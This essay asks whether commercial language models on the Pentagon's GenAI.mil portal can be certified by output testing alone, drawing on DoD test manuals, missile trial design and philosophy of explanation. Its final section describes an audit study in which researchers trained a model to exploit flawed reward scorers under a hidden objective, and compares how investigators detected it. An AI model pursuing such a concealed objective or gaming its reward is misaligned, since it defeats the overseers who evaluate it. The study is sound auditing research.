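# Certifying general-purpose AI models by testing alone, without an explanation of how they work

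## What an operator needs to be able to predict

Test and evaluation is the military practice of running trials of a system and judging from the results what it will do in use. Armed forces use it to decide whether a radar, a missile or a piece of software is ready for the people who will depend on it. If the results are satisfactory, the responsible body certifies that the system is fit for stated uses under stated conditions. Since December 2025 the American military has offered its whole workforce large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. These models accept almost any request, and their developers can only partly explain why a model gives one answer rather than another. Whether trials alone can justify certifying such a model is an open question.

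Black-box testing means judging a system only by its outputs for chosen inputs, without using knowledge of its internal workings. For example, a tester might have a model summarise five hundred reports and then mark the summaries, without examining the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour after training.

An explanation is an account of what causes a system's outputs, good enough to say how they would change if the conditions changed. Engineers know that a radar loses range in heavy rain because the drops absorb and scatter the signal, so they can estimate the loss in rain heavier than any that fell on the test range. Nobody can explain or predict a language model's outputs in this way. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon's rules for the operational testing of AI, contrasts conventional software, whose decision logic programmers write by hand, with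 AI systems, which derive theirs from patterns in training data. It adds that such models often behave partly at random and commonly depend on their operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate.

The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications over a specific dataset. This definition suits what testers call a narrow system, which does one task and has inputs and outputs that a tester can list or bound. For example, when software sorts aerial photographs into "vehicle" and "no vehicle", each photograph has one right answer, so a tester can count how many the software gets right. A general-purpose model accepts open-ended inputs and performs many tasks that nobody individually designed it for, such as summarizing a report, translating a letter and writing code. A ten-page report has no single right summary, and two competent officers would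 write different ones and might disagree about whether an omission matters.

### The officer and the assistant

Suppose a military headquarters has a language-model assistant that summarizes incoming reports and drafts plans. An officer on night duty must get through forty reports before the commander's morning briefing. One report includes a remark that a bridge can carry only light vehicles. The assistant's summary lists the bridge as open, and its draft plan sends fuel trucks across. All forty summaries read equally well, so nothing on the screen distinguishes this one from the thirty-nine sound ones.

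The case is invented, but similar tools exist. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that a "Spot Report Agent" his team had built cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. At U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, specialists built a tool during the Iran war that summarizes the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports this second-hand from an interview in the trade outlet DefenseScoop, and notes that DefenseScoop reported no independent check of the time savings.

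Both officials' figures concern speed. The saving lasts only as long as the officer does not redo the work: someone who rereads every source to check a 90-second report is back at 20 minutes. To rely on the assistant, the officer needs predictive grasp, the ability to say in advance how often, under which conditions and in which cases the system will fail. That comes down to three questions:

- How often will it fail in this work?
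- Under which conditions will it fail?
- Will it fail in the case before me?

Nobody can answer these questions until somebody has decided what counts as a failure. For the morning briefing, a failure might be any error or omission that could change the commander's decision. The bridge would count, but a misspelt village name would count only if another village had a similar name.

In an invented example, testers check 200 summaries and find a serious error in 6, a failure rate of 3%. If the headquarters summarizes forty reports a night, it should expect a little over one bad summary per night. That estimate is enough to decide whether the tool is worth having and how many people should check its work.

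Now let half of those 200 reports be plain and half contain contradictory information, and let all six errors fall in the contradictory half. The rate is then 0 in 100 for plain reports (which does not prove that the true rate is zero) and 6 in 100 for contradictory ones. Writing *F* for a failure, the overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of report is:

P(*F*) = P(plain) × P(*F* | plain) + P(contradictory) × P(*F* | contradictory) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03

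In a crisis, contradictory reports might make up nine-tenths of the traffic. The expected failure rate would then rise to 5.4%, even though the model has not changed. An officer who knows only the 3% figure will trust the summaries too much when they matter most. Knowing the conditions under which the model tends to fail would let the officer move the checkers to the contradictory reports.

Knowing that 6% of such summaries contain a serious error gives the officer a reason to check the one on the screen, but it doesn't tell the officer whether that summary contains one. For that, the officer needs something that separates bad outputs from good ones, such as a warning sign in the output, an independent second reading, or an explanation of what leads the model to drop a qualifying phrase. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* mentions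 one candidate, pointing out that staff with access to three models can get "a first, second and third opinion". Disagreement among the models gives the officer grounds to look at the source, but agreement tells the officer less than it seems to, because three models can misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way.

If a sensor has been tested in rain, an operator who can see that it is raining often has most of the information needed to judge whether to trust the current reading. But a language model's user may not be able to see the conditions that affect its reliability, and nobody has a complete list of the features of a report that cause a model to make mistakes.

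### Commercial models on GenAI.mil

The problem matters in practice because many people use these models. GenAI.mil, the portal through which Pentagon staff reach commercial AI products, opened on 9 December 2025, offering only a version of Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, wrote in a memo to the workforce that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". The rollout was so abrupt that at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had created the pop-up advertising it.

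Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. The Department of War, as the department has called itself since a 2025 presidential order, counted more than a million unique users after two months, according to its *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.2 million in April, and MeriTalk reported more than 1.7 million by the end of August, out of a workforce of over 3 million. The latest figure, given by a senior official and dated 24 September, is more than 2 million users in one week, according to Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

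These counts all come from officials, and they do not all measure the same thing. DefenseScoop (2026) quoted the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, as saying in June that a million and a half people were using AI "every day". The Department of War's own totals for the portal's first six months, over 1.6 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts, fit occasional use much better. Even 90 million prompts would come to fewer than sixty per person in half a year. Even so, if one output in a thousand were seriously wrong (an assumed rate, not a measured one), staff would have received tens of thousands of seriously wrong outputs in that time.

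On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government to the portal. Anthropic's Claude is missing because the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The officer's difficulty is that the output of such models in general is, in Vincent's words, "convincing but not always correct".

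The new products are accredited at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorization for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The accreditation concerns data protection, and the testing that officials have described in public concerns security too. A former defense official told Nextgov, for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), that preparing a model for the portal is "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate computing environment for the model, and the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. The preparation also includes anticipating what users may ask for, which is the part closest to the officer's concerns, but the official gave no results from it.

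None of this shows how often a summary omits a weight limit. The Department of War's announcement of ChatGPT Mil covers the accreditation, the main features and the kinds of work the product supports, but gives no accuracy results. When the portal launched, the department claimed that checking Gemini's output against Google Search makes it reliable and "dramatically reduces" the risk of hallucinations (generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source), but it gave no figures. The department may well have run accuracy trials without sharing the results, but users cannot base predictions on results they haven't seen.

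Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they do not want the portal's models used in combat. An OpenAI official suggested that Northern Command, which defends North America, could use ChatGPT Mil for planning, resource allocation and disaster response, and that logisticians could use it to reconcile supply updates and draft transport requirements. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* lists summarizing policy and guidance documents and writing reports among OpenAI's intended uses. The invented assistant fits these uses, and its mistakes could send trucks to the wrong bridge on a relief mission as easily as in a war.

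### A test manual without generative AI

The Pentagon has a procedure for testing whether users can predict an AI system. DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, a year before GenAI.mil opened, governs operational testing, the trials that show whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions. The manual requires testers to assess how often a system does its assigned tasks correctly and how well the user can predict and interpret its actions across its whole range of operation, including when it goes outside the range in which it was expected to perform. Testers must also assess whether users recognize unexpected behaviour and react in time. Some of the evidence must come from an independent set of test data that the developers never see, that shares no items with the training data, and that includes examples unlike those in training.

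This is close to a demand for predictive grasp. However, the Department of Defense focused the manual on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with the correct answers attached, and which the department called the most mature area for its test procedures. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results), generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and "other advanced types of AI". The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for these mature. The manual still includes hallucinations in its glossary and as an example of what test plans should allow for, so the department evidently knew of the most typical failure of generative AI.

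The exclusion means that the manual's requirements do not apply to the models on GenAI.mil. It does not forbid anyone to use or test a generative model.

By December 2026 the manual was two years old, with no known revision. In July 2026 the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the original date and no change number. The test office's page on the manuals, DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, mentioned no new version that month, and neither did the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* in June. The manual may have been revised in the autumn without drawing public attention. The change log does list a February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI, which is testing done while a system is still being developed. But the Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, which is in charge of that work at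 the Pentagon, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging" in its *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

For the AI it does cover, the manual requires program managers to give testers the model's training data and technical specifications, so testers don't have to work from outputs alone. A headquarters that wants a certificate for a commercial language model may have neither, and it has no mature procedure to follow. It can still run a great many trials. The case for certifying on that basis is that enough testing could replace explanation, so a certifier could predict what a model will do without knowing how it works. Testing already seems to do this for weapons, which armed forces accept based on trials, and for medicines, some of which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how they worked.

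## How military testing turns a few trials into predictions

An air force may be able to fire a new missile only a few dozen times in trials, but its pilots will fire it at combinations of distance, height and angle that nobody tested. Testers therefore choose trials whose results also indicate what would happen in those combinations.

Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, describe the usual way of doing this in four steps. They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit corporation that runs research centres for the American government, and their subject was the testing of machines that make decisions. For an invented air-to-air missile, the steps would go as follows:

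1. Identify the uses. The missile has to bring down enemy aircraft.
2. Choose outcomes that testers can measure. They could record hits and misses, but the distance in metres by which the missile misses tells them more.
3. Identify the conditions that affect the outcome, which testers call factors. Here they are the range to the target, the altitude, and the target's aspect, meaning the angle from which the missile approaches it.
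4. Choose the test points, the combinations of factor values to try, so that the results support conclusions about the other combinations.

### Twenty-seven firings

Suppose the testers try each factor at three values: ranges of 10, 20 and 30 kilometres, altitudes of 1, 5 and 9 kilometres, and angles of 0 (head-on), 90 and 180 degrees. Covering every combination takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 test points, or 27 missiles at one firing each. The testers need the third value to see whether results follow a straight line or a curve as a factor changes, because a straight line can be drawn through any two results.

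Every firing gives information about all three factors. Nine of the 27 missiles fly at each range, nine at each altitude and nine at each angle. Testers can therefore compare the average of nine short-range firings with the average of nine long-range firings, and averaging cancels out much of the luck in individual shots.

Say that the missile, fired head-on at an altitude of 5 kilometres, misses by 2 metres at a range of 10 kilometres, 3 metres at 20 and 6 metres at 30. To estimate the miss at 25 kilometres, a tester can fit a curve through these results. Writing *x* for (range − 20) / 10, so that the three ranges become −1, 0 and 1, the curve is:

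miss = 3 + 2*x* + *x*²

At 25 kilometres, *x* is 0.5 and the estimated miss is 4.25 metres, although nobody fired a missile at that range. Estimating a result between tested values is called interpolation.

A curve of the same kind for all three factors has ten coefficients: one constant, three slopes, three bends, and three terms for pairs of factors (range may matter more at low altitude, for example). Estimating them takes at least ten test points. The other 17 firings let the testers measure how far single shots scatter around the curve and so give their estimates a margin of error. If the missiles were very expensive, the testers could manage with fewer firings.

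The result is a map of where the missile does well and where it does badly. Porter and colleagues see producing this map as the purpose of testing. Developers use it to find flaws, and leaders use it to decide whether the system is worth the money. Users need it most, because they have to know when to rely on the system.

Armed forces gather these results in two kinds of trial. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still working on the design. They might fire at a drone that flies straight and level, hold every factor at its planned value, and fix whatever fails. In operational testing, an ordinary crew fires at a target that turns hard and releases decoys. Tight control makes it easier to learn what each factor does, while realistic trials can expose factors nobody had thought of. For the headquarters assistant, a developmental trial might use reports in which testers have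 planted contradictions, and an operational trial might have tired staff officers use it during a large exercise.

### The physics behind the curve

The estimate of 4.25 metres assumes that accuracy doesn't change abruptly between 20 and 30 kilometres. No missiles were fired at ranges in between, so engineers rely on knowing why missiles miss at long range. Once the motor has burned out, air resistance slows the missile, and a slower missile turns less sharply. It loses speed and turning ability gradually, so a missile that does well at 20 kilometres and tolerably at 30 is unlikely to fail badly at 25.

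Knowing the causes matters even more beyond the tested range. Suppose the battery that powers the steering fins runs flat after 35 kilometres of flight. At 40 kilometres, where *x* is 2, the curve predicts a miss of 11 metres, but the missile would miss by hundreds of metres. The 27 results would not reveal this, but an engineer who knew the battery's limit would not apply the curve at 40 kilometres.

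This dependence on causes is central to Porter and colleagues' argument. Their example is an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of conditions within which it can fly safely. Testers know from aerodynamics roughly where the envelope ends, so they can test near its edges and infer that the aircraft is safe inside them and fails outside. The remaining uncertainty comes from imprecise measurements, imperfectly run trials and unrecorded factors. Aerospace engineers are sure that the factors they vary are the ones that drive the aircraft's performance.

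Conventional weapons testing is therefore not purely black-box. A tester may record only where the missile went, but uses knowledge of how missiles work to choose which factors to vary, how to space the test points and where to stop relying on the fitted curve. This makes the long record of accepting weapons based on trials weaker support than it seems for certifying a language model by its outputs alone.

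A good theory of flight applies to many different aircraft. Porter and colleagues point out that knowledge of decision-making software doesn't carry over in the same way, because two systems that do the same job may reach their decisions in entirely different ways. Test results from last year's model may therefore not apply to this year's.

### The landmine and the sentinel robot

A landmine and a robot that shoots any enemy who comes too close perform much the same task, as Porter and colleagues observe, but the mine is easier to predict, even though the robot may make better decisions. Because testers know that enough pressure sets off a simple mine, they can infer without a single trial that it will not distinguish an enemy soldier from a civilian, and commanders can write rules for its use accordingly. To make similar inferences about the robot, testers would have to know how it recognizes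 an enemy and judges distance. Without that knowledge, they can't tell whether a farmer carrying a spade in the snow resembles any of the cases they tried.

A system can also pass its tests by using the wrong information. Many roads have a kerb or bank at the edge, and Porter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has learned to find the edge by looking for this rise in the ground. It passes every test on such roads, then reaches a clifftop road, detects no rise and drives off the cliff. The car follows the same rule there as everywhere else, but its testers were mistaken about what the rule was.

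Tests of the headquarters assistant could mislead in the same way. Suppose it correctly reports the weight limit of every bridge in a hundred test reports, all of which give the limit on its own line. The testers conclude that it handles weight limits well, when it actually handles prominent facts well and drops a limit mentioned in passing. They varied the bridges and the limits but didn't notice that the limit was equally prominent in every report.

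Such mistakes are especially likely with a system that writes like a person. Porter and colleagues describe common sense as a set of assumptions about how humans make decisions, and warn that people apply these assumptions to machines at their own risk. An officer would expect a colleague who can summarize a complicated legal annex to notice the weight limit on a bridge, but a language model's ability to do the first is poor evidence that it can do the second.

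They advise testers to look for unpredictable behaviour rather than merely undesirable behaviour. If testers know that the assistant always omits weight limits, the headquarters can work around the failure by ordering its planners to look them up. An unexpected success, however, is a reason to trust the testers' other predictions less. If they were sure that the assistant would garble a report full of abbreviations and it produced a perfect summary, they have misunderstood something about how it works. A tester who follows this advice would write down the expected result before each trial and count wrong expectations as well as errors.

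The advice has limits, because unpredictable failures matter most when nobody can show that they are rare. Suppose one tool fails on every report that contains a table, which is a tenth of all reports, and another fails once in 10,000 summaries for no visible reason. The first is more predictable, since officers can read the reports with tables themselves. But at a headquarters that summarizes forty reports a night, the second tool would fail about once in 250 nights, and most commanders would probably prefer it.

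### What a random sample can show without a theory

Taken literally, Porter and colleagues' claim that "valid generalization is not possible without a model" is too strong. They use "model" to mean an understanding of the factors that affect the outcome.

Suppose the headquarters received 50,000 reports last year. Testers draw 500 at random, have the assistant summarize them, and find serious errors in 10 of the summaries. They can estimate that the assistant would make serious errors on about 2% of all 50,000 reports, with a margin of error that depends mainly on the sample size. They don't need to know what causes the errors. Because every report has the same chance of selection, the features that cause errors tend to appear about as often in the sample as in the whole collection.

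This estimate holds for last year's reports and for the version of the assistant that the testers used. It may not hold for a later version, or in a crisis if the reports are different. It is also a poor guide to rare kinds of report. If one kind makes up 1 in 5,000, a sample of 500 has about a nine in ten chance of containing none. The estimate also doesn't cover misleading text planted by an enemy, who will choose whichever wording works best for him.

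Testers can reweight the estimate for a crisis with more contradictory reports, as in the earlier calculation that gave 5.4%. However, this assumes that the assistant handles contradictory reports as well in a crisis as in peacetime. Peacetime contradictions might be mostly typing errors, while wartime ones might come from two units that disagree about who holds a town. Whether the two kinds are equally hard for the assistant depends on what causes its errors, which testers cannot learn from a sample of peacetime reports.

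Testers can learn something about causes without looking inside the model. They might take 400 reports, choose half at random, and add to each of those a sentence that contradicts an earlier one. If the assistant makes 4 serious errors in the 200 unaltered reports and 18 in the 200 altered ones, the added sentence almost certainly caused the increase. The reason might be the contradiction or just the extra text, and a second trial with a harmless sentence of the same length would help show which.

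Porter and colleagues allow for this kind of work. For neural networks, which include language models, they suggest building an account of the system's decisions from data, partly by systematically mapping inputs to outputs. They warn that this takes a lot of realistic data, as well as expertise that the Pentagon's workforce may lack. Their argument supports the claim that testers need some account of what drives the outputs to predict failures outside the conditions they sampled. It doesn't prove that they have to get that account by examining the model's internal workings.

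### The Pentagon's testers on machine learning

The Pentagon's own specialists doubt that such an account exists for machine learning, the method of building systems from examples that produces language models. On an undated web page, the Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment explains that when a system can be in a very large number of states, testers can test it comprehensively only if they can describe its performance envelope. They can then interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them. According to the office, machine-learning systems have no underlying theory to supply this description, and they often react chaotically to small changes in their input. The office also states that it does not yet have a formally approved policy for testing them.

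The office has published two more detailed guidebooks. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) describes traditional comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because these models are sensitive to small changes and their outputs depend on their training data in complicated ways. As a result, testers find it hard to generalize from particular trials, which was the purpose of the missile's 27 firings.

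The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) deals with machines that act in the physical world without continuous human control. It uses "coverage" to mean the range of input conditions under which people understand a system. Repeating one trial many times shows how much the results vary but adds nothing to coverage. The guidebook estimates that the possible conditions for an autonomous system could easily run to billions or trillions of combinations.

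The September guidebook lists ten factors for the weather alone, from temperature to the angle of the sun. At three values each, as for the missile, they give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Nine more factors for terrain and traffic would bring the total to more than a billion. A large number of possible conditions does not by itself make testing impractical. A missile's range can take countless values, but testing three was enough because engineers knew that performance changes gradually with range. In the September guidebook, the Department of Defense notes that black-box components may have no physics model that consistently predicts their outputs, and concludes that they need comprehensive testing of the whole system. Taken together with the February guidebook, this means that testers who lack such a model need comprehensive testing but have too many combinations to make it practical.

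The September guidebook gives an example similar to the car at the cliff. A vehicle's vision software might stop the vehicle whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. The vehicle would stop at every stop sign in the test, and nobody would learn that the software ignores shape until it detected something else of the same colour. The Department of Defense explains that the exact patterns a model uses depend on its training data, so reading the program code may not reveal them.

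A model may also pass by luck when it is tested on only a few of a vast number of possible inputs. In the February guidebook, the Department of Defense therefore asks for evidence that a model makes its decisions for the right reasons. It calls access to information about how a model reaches its outputs "visibility", and some of the methods it recommends for gaining it need only inputs and outputs. One of them, LIME, makes small changes to an input, such as leaving out words, and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the output. The formula holds only for inputs close to the original. LIME also works best when the output is a number, so it suits a risk score better than a written summary.

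Metamorphic testing is more promising for the headquarters assistant. Testers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, so they can detect a fault even when nobody can write down the one right answer. Swapping two unrelated paragraphs of a report should leave the facts in the summary the same, while lowering the bridge's limit from 60 tonnes to 10 should change the summary. Passing such a test shows only that the model handled those particular changes correctly.

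The February guidebook also warns that typical and worst-case behaviour are not linked in machine-learning systems as they are in physical systems, and that developers who improve the average may make the worst cases worse. For example, an update that cut the assistant's error rate from 3% to 2% could still make its rarest errors more dangerous.

These are all practitioners' judgements, and "chaotically" is too strong for some systems. Software that recognizes vehicles in photographs may get worse fairly steadily as fog thickens. Testers can check this for a particular system by holding back some test points, predicting their results from the others, and comparing the predictions with the actual results. If the predictions are good, interpolation works for conditions like those tested, even if no one can explain how the system works.

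With the assistant, the problem starts earlier, because nothing is halfway between a supply report and an account of an ambush in the way that 25 kilometres is halfway between 20 and 30. Testers can vary the length of a report, and a five-page report does fall between a one-page and a ten-page one. But the three reports will also differ in subject, author, layout and wording, any of which might matter more than length.

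Neither guidebook was written for such an assistant. The Department of Defense left problems specific to testing generative AI to later editions of the February guidebook, and excluded decision aids that do not physically act from the September one. The reasons it gives for the difficulty still apply, because testers have no theory for identifying which untested reports resemble the ones they tried.

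### The rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's most formal requirements for testing machines that make decisions apply to weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, such as guided missiles. The directive may already be out of date, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update it within 90 days and review it every year. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due in early September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, and the latest known text dates from January 2023.

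That text requires realistic developmental and operational testing. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapons under that office's oversight have met the standards in realistic conditions. The trials must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. They must also give confidence that it will stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended and, if it cannot, will break off the attack or ask the operator before continuing.

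In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense wrote that these measures "will ensure" such results. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, because no limited number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an opponent who is trying to defeat it. The directive's main policy section does not specify how much confidence is enough.

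Testing continues after approval. Under the 2023 text, the armed services must test any changes to a weapon after its initial operational trials, and must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. Senior officials must review an approved autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Such changes are common in war. In its September guidebook, the Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, which was designed for stationary targets such as buildings but which crews later worked out how to use against moving vehicles.

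It is hard to tell when a change to a machine learning model is big enough to matter. An engineer who fits a larger battery to a missile can work out which trials to repeat. But a model's performance changes every time developers retrain it on new data, and the Department of Defense acknowledges in the February guidebook that nobody can generally predict how, or by how much. A small update may therefore need as much retesting as a large one, because only new trials will show whether its effects are small.

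The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to the headquarters assistant, even if the assistant drafts a plan that sends fuel trucks across a weak bridge. The Department of Defense requires weapons to be tested, and it also requires their designers to use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, to a degree that fits the possible consequences of an unintended attack. A certifier who has only a commercial model's outputs could run realistic trials and repeat them after each update, but would struggle to meet that second requirement.

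## Choosing the evidence: tests alone or tests with inside access

Before running any trials, a certifier has to decide whether to judge the headquarters assistant by its outputs alone or also seek inside access, meaning access to the model's weights, its training data or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input). Inside access does not necessarily provide an explanation, since a laboratory can have all of a model's weights and still be unable to explain why the model produced even a single sentence.

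The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for technologies that personnel can audit and explain. Several philosophers think such requirements are misguided, because good test results are reason enough to rely on a system nobody can explain.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) makes a well-known version of this argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without an agreed explanation of why it works. Doctors judged both drugs by their effects on patients. London concludes that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, proven accuracy should count for more than an explanation.

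Relying on a plausible explanation can also do harm. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to patients who had survived heart attacks, because these heartbeats often precede sudden death. In a randomized trial published in 1989, patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. A certifier with a convincing account of how the assistant picks out important facts should therefore still count its errors.

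But the comparison with medicine has a weak point. Suppose researchers give 2,000 adults with high blood pressure 100 milligrams of a drug each day and count strokes over five years. They fix the population, dose and outcome before the trial starts, so a doctor who prescribes the same dose to a similar adult is hardly going beyond what they tested. The assistant has no fixed population, because its users can type anything. The nearest thing to a dose is the length of the input and the instructions and tools that come with it, which change from one request to the next. The outcome changes too, because summaries and plans are good in different ways. A doctor wouldn't treat pneumonia with a drug because it prevents strokes, but staff who have seen good summaries will soon ask the same assistant for plans.

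Medicine also benefits because patients' bodies work in much the same way and this year's pill contains the same molecule as last year's. Even when no one knows how a drug produces its effect, regulators have evidence about what happens to it in the body. Companies study how the body absorbs the drug and breaks it down, which is how doctors know to lower some doses for patients with failing kidneys.

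London's supporters can reply that a certifier can fix the same things a drug trial fixes. The headquarters could certify one frozen version of the assistant, with fixed instructions, for summarizing logistics reports of up to ten pages, and count any error that could change the commander's decision as a failure. The comparison with drug trials then holds fairly well. But the headquarters has turned a general-purpose model into something close to a narrow system, and has no certificate for the other things people want it to do.

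### Trusting a process for its track record

Durán and Formanek (2018) put the argument more generally in *Grounds for Trust*. They start from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can justifiably believe that there is a cup on the table without knowing any optics. Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations that run through too many steps for anyone to follow, and call the result computational reliabilism. They draw evidence of reliability from four sources:

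- checks that the program carries out its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions;
- the record of past successes and failures;
- the judgement of experts.

Some of this evidence is hard to get for a language model. Testers can compare its summaries with the original reports, but they have no written equations that it is supposed to follow. Each new version at least partly resets its track record. Feedback on its errors is also poor. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a headquarters may never learn that a summary left out a bridge's weight limit unless a truck reaches the bridge.

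Reliabilism has an older difficulty, the generality problem. Any output belongs to many classes, and the process may be reliable for some but not others. In the invented test of 200 summaries, the assistant made serious errors on 3% of all reports and 6% of the contradictory ones. The rate might be 30% for contradictory reports that mention the crucial fact only in passing. All three figures could be correct, and the summary on the officer's screen could belong to all three classes. A reliabilist can answer that the officer should use the narrowest class that he can recognize and that has enough test results. That is sensible advice, but somebody has to think of the class first, and as with the missile, doing so takes some idea of what causes the errors.

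Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people who call for interpretable systems seldom make clear what they mean, and that they want interpretability as a means to other goals, which they can often achieve in another way. For instance, someone who wants to know whether a hiring program discriminates can compare its decisions across groups of applicants. A certifier wants to predict failures, so on Krishnan's approach, inside access is worthwhile only if it improves those predictions more than the same effort spent on further testing would.

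Lawyers have reached similar conclusions. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, sort systems by whether their outputs have been validated and whether they can be explained. For high-stakes work, they would require validation but not explainability. They also warn that validation must not become an excuse for secrecy, and want developers to pay for explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit large. They leave to future research how far anyone can establish validity in a system that keeps changing, which is a large part of the problem for a commercial language model.

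### Dogs, handlers and colleagues

Armies let staff officers plan convoys without examining their brains. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, makes a similar point about the dogs that armies train for combat. A handler has no access to the dog's mind, but can usually predict what it will do and knows when it is likely to misbehave. Wood says he can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, including a faster, more frantic kind that means it is searching for food it knows is nearby. Telling a stranger this would not help much, because the stranger doesn't know how fast the dog normally sniffs. Wood expects that even an animal psychologist, who knows far more about why dogs do things, would predict his dog's behavior less well than he does.

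Wood concludes that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair a system. A soldier overseeing it in combat has little time to read them, and an explanation short enough to use will probably leave out some of what mattered. It may also mislead. Wood describes an image classifier for which researchers produced two nearly identical heat maps of the same photograph, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute.

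Even if Wood's argument is right, the certifier still has to help people predict how a system will behave. Wood wants the people in charge of a system to know when it will fail, and thinks they can learn this from long experience with it. He says this requires extensive training and testing, a dedicated handler for each system or small group of systems, and no further learning once the system is in use. GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week, few of whom can be dedicated handlers. If the developer replaces the model, an officer's feel for the old version may lead to mistakes.

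Human colleagues are also easier to predict because we know something about how people learn and what makes them fail. An examiner who watches a pilot land safely in three crosswinds expects her to manage a fourth partly because of this knowledge. We also know that people get worse when they are tired. Someone who hasn't understood a report often writes a vague summary, which warns the reader, but the assistant's sentence about the open bridge is fluent and gives no such warning.

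Wood could reply that familiarity may still work if the headquarters keeps one version of the model for a year. The headquarters could check this without inside access by asking experienced officers and newcomers to mark the summaries they distrust before anyone compares them with the reports. If the experienced officers were no better at spotting inaccurate summaries, there would be little reason to rely on their confidence.

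### The case for opening the model

Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, want armed forces to see more than a system's outputs. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* draws on their research on mission planning. Some of the methods they use assume that small changes in the input produce small changes in the result. Military operations often break that assumption, and a customer who doesn't know that a product depends on it won't know when to stop trusting the product.

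Companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, so Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest contracts that keep a system closed to the general market but let trusted government partners audit it. They admit that explanations of even a fairly simple system, such as one that detects objects in images, often get worse when the data change. They argue from experience and report no test of whether audits improve predictions.

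Tests of outputs can miss a shortcut, such as the car's use of the kerb to find the edge of the road. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) think that inside analysis is most needed for finding intentions that do not show in the outputs, verifying that a model lacks a capability, and providing guarantees that have to hold beyond the tested inputs.

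The second use is further off than the first, because to verify from the inside that a model cannot do something, an analyst would need a nearly complete account of how it works. Barez and colleagues themselves report that analyses often identify one internal pathway behind a behaviour without showing that there are no others. An analyst with partial tools may well find a problem, but finding none proves little, and the same is true for testers who work from outputs.

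### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Researchers can compare the two kinds of evidence by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and seeing which investigators discover it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to give whatever answers would get high ratings from the flawed scoring programs used in training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then looked for anything wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had planted. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

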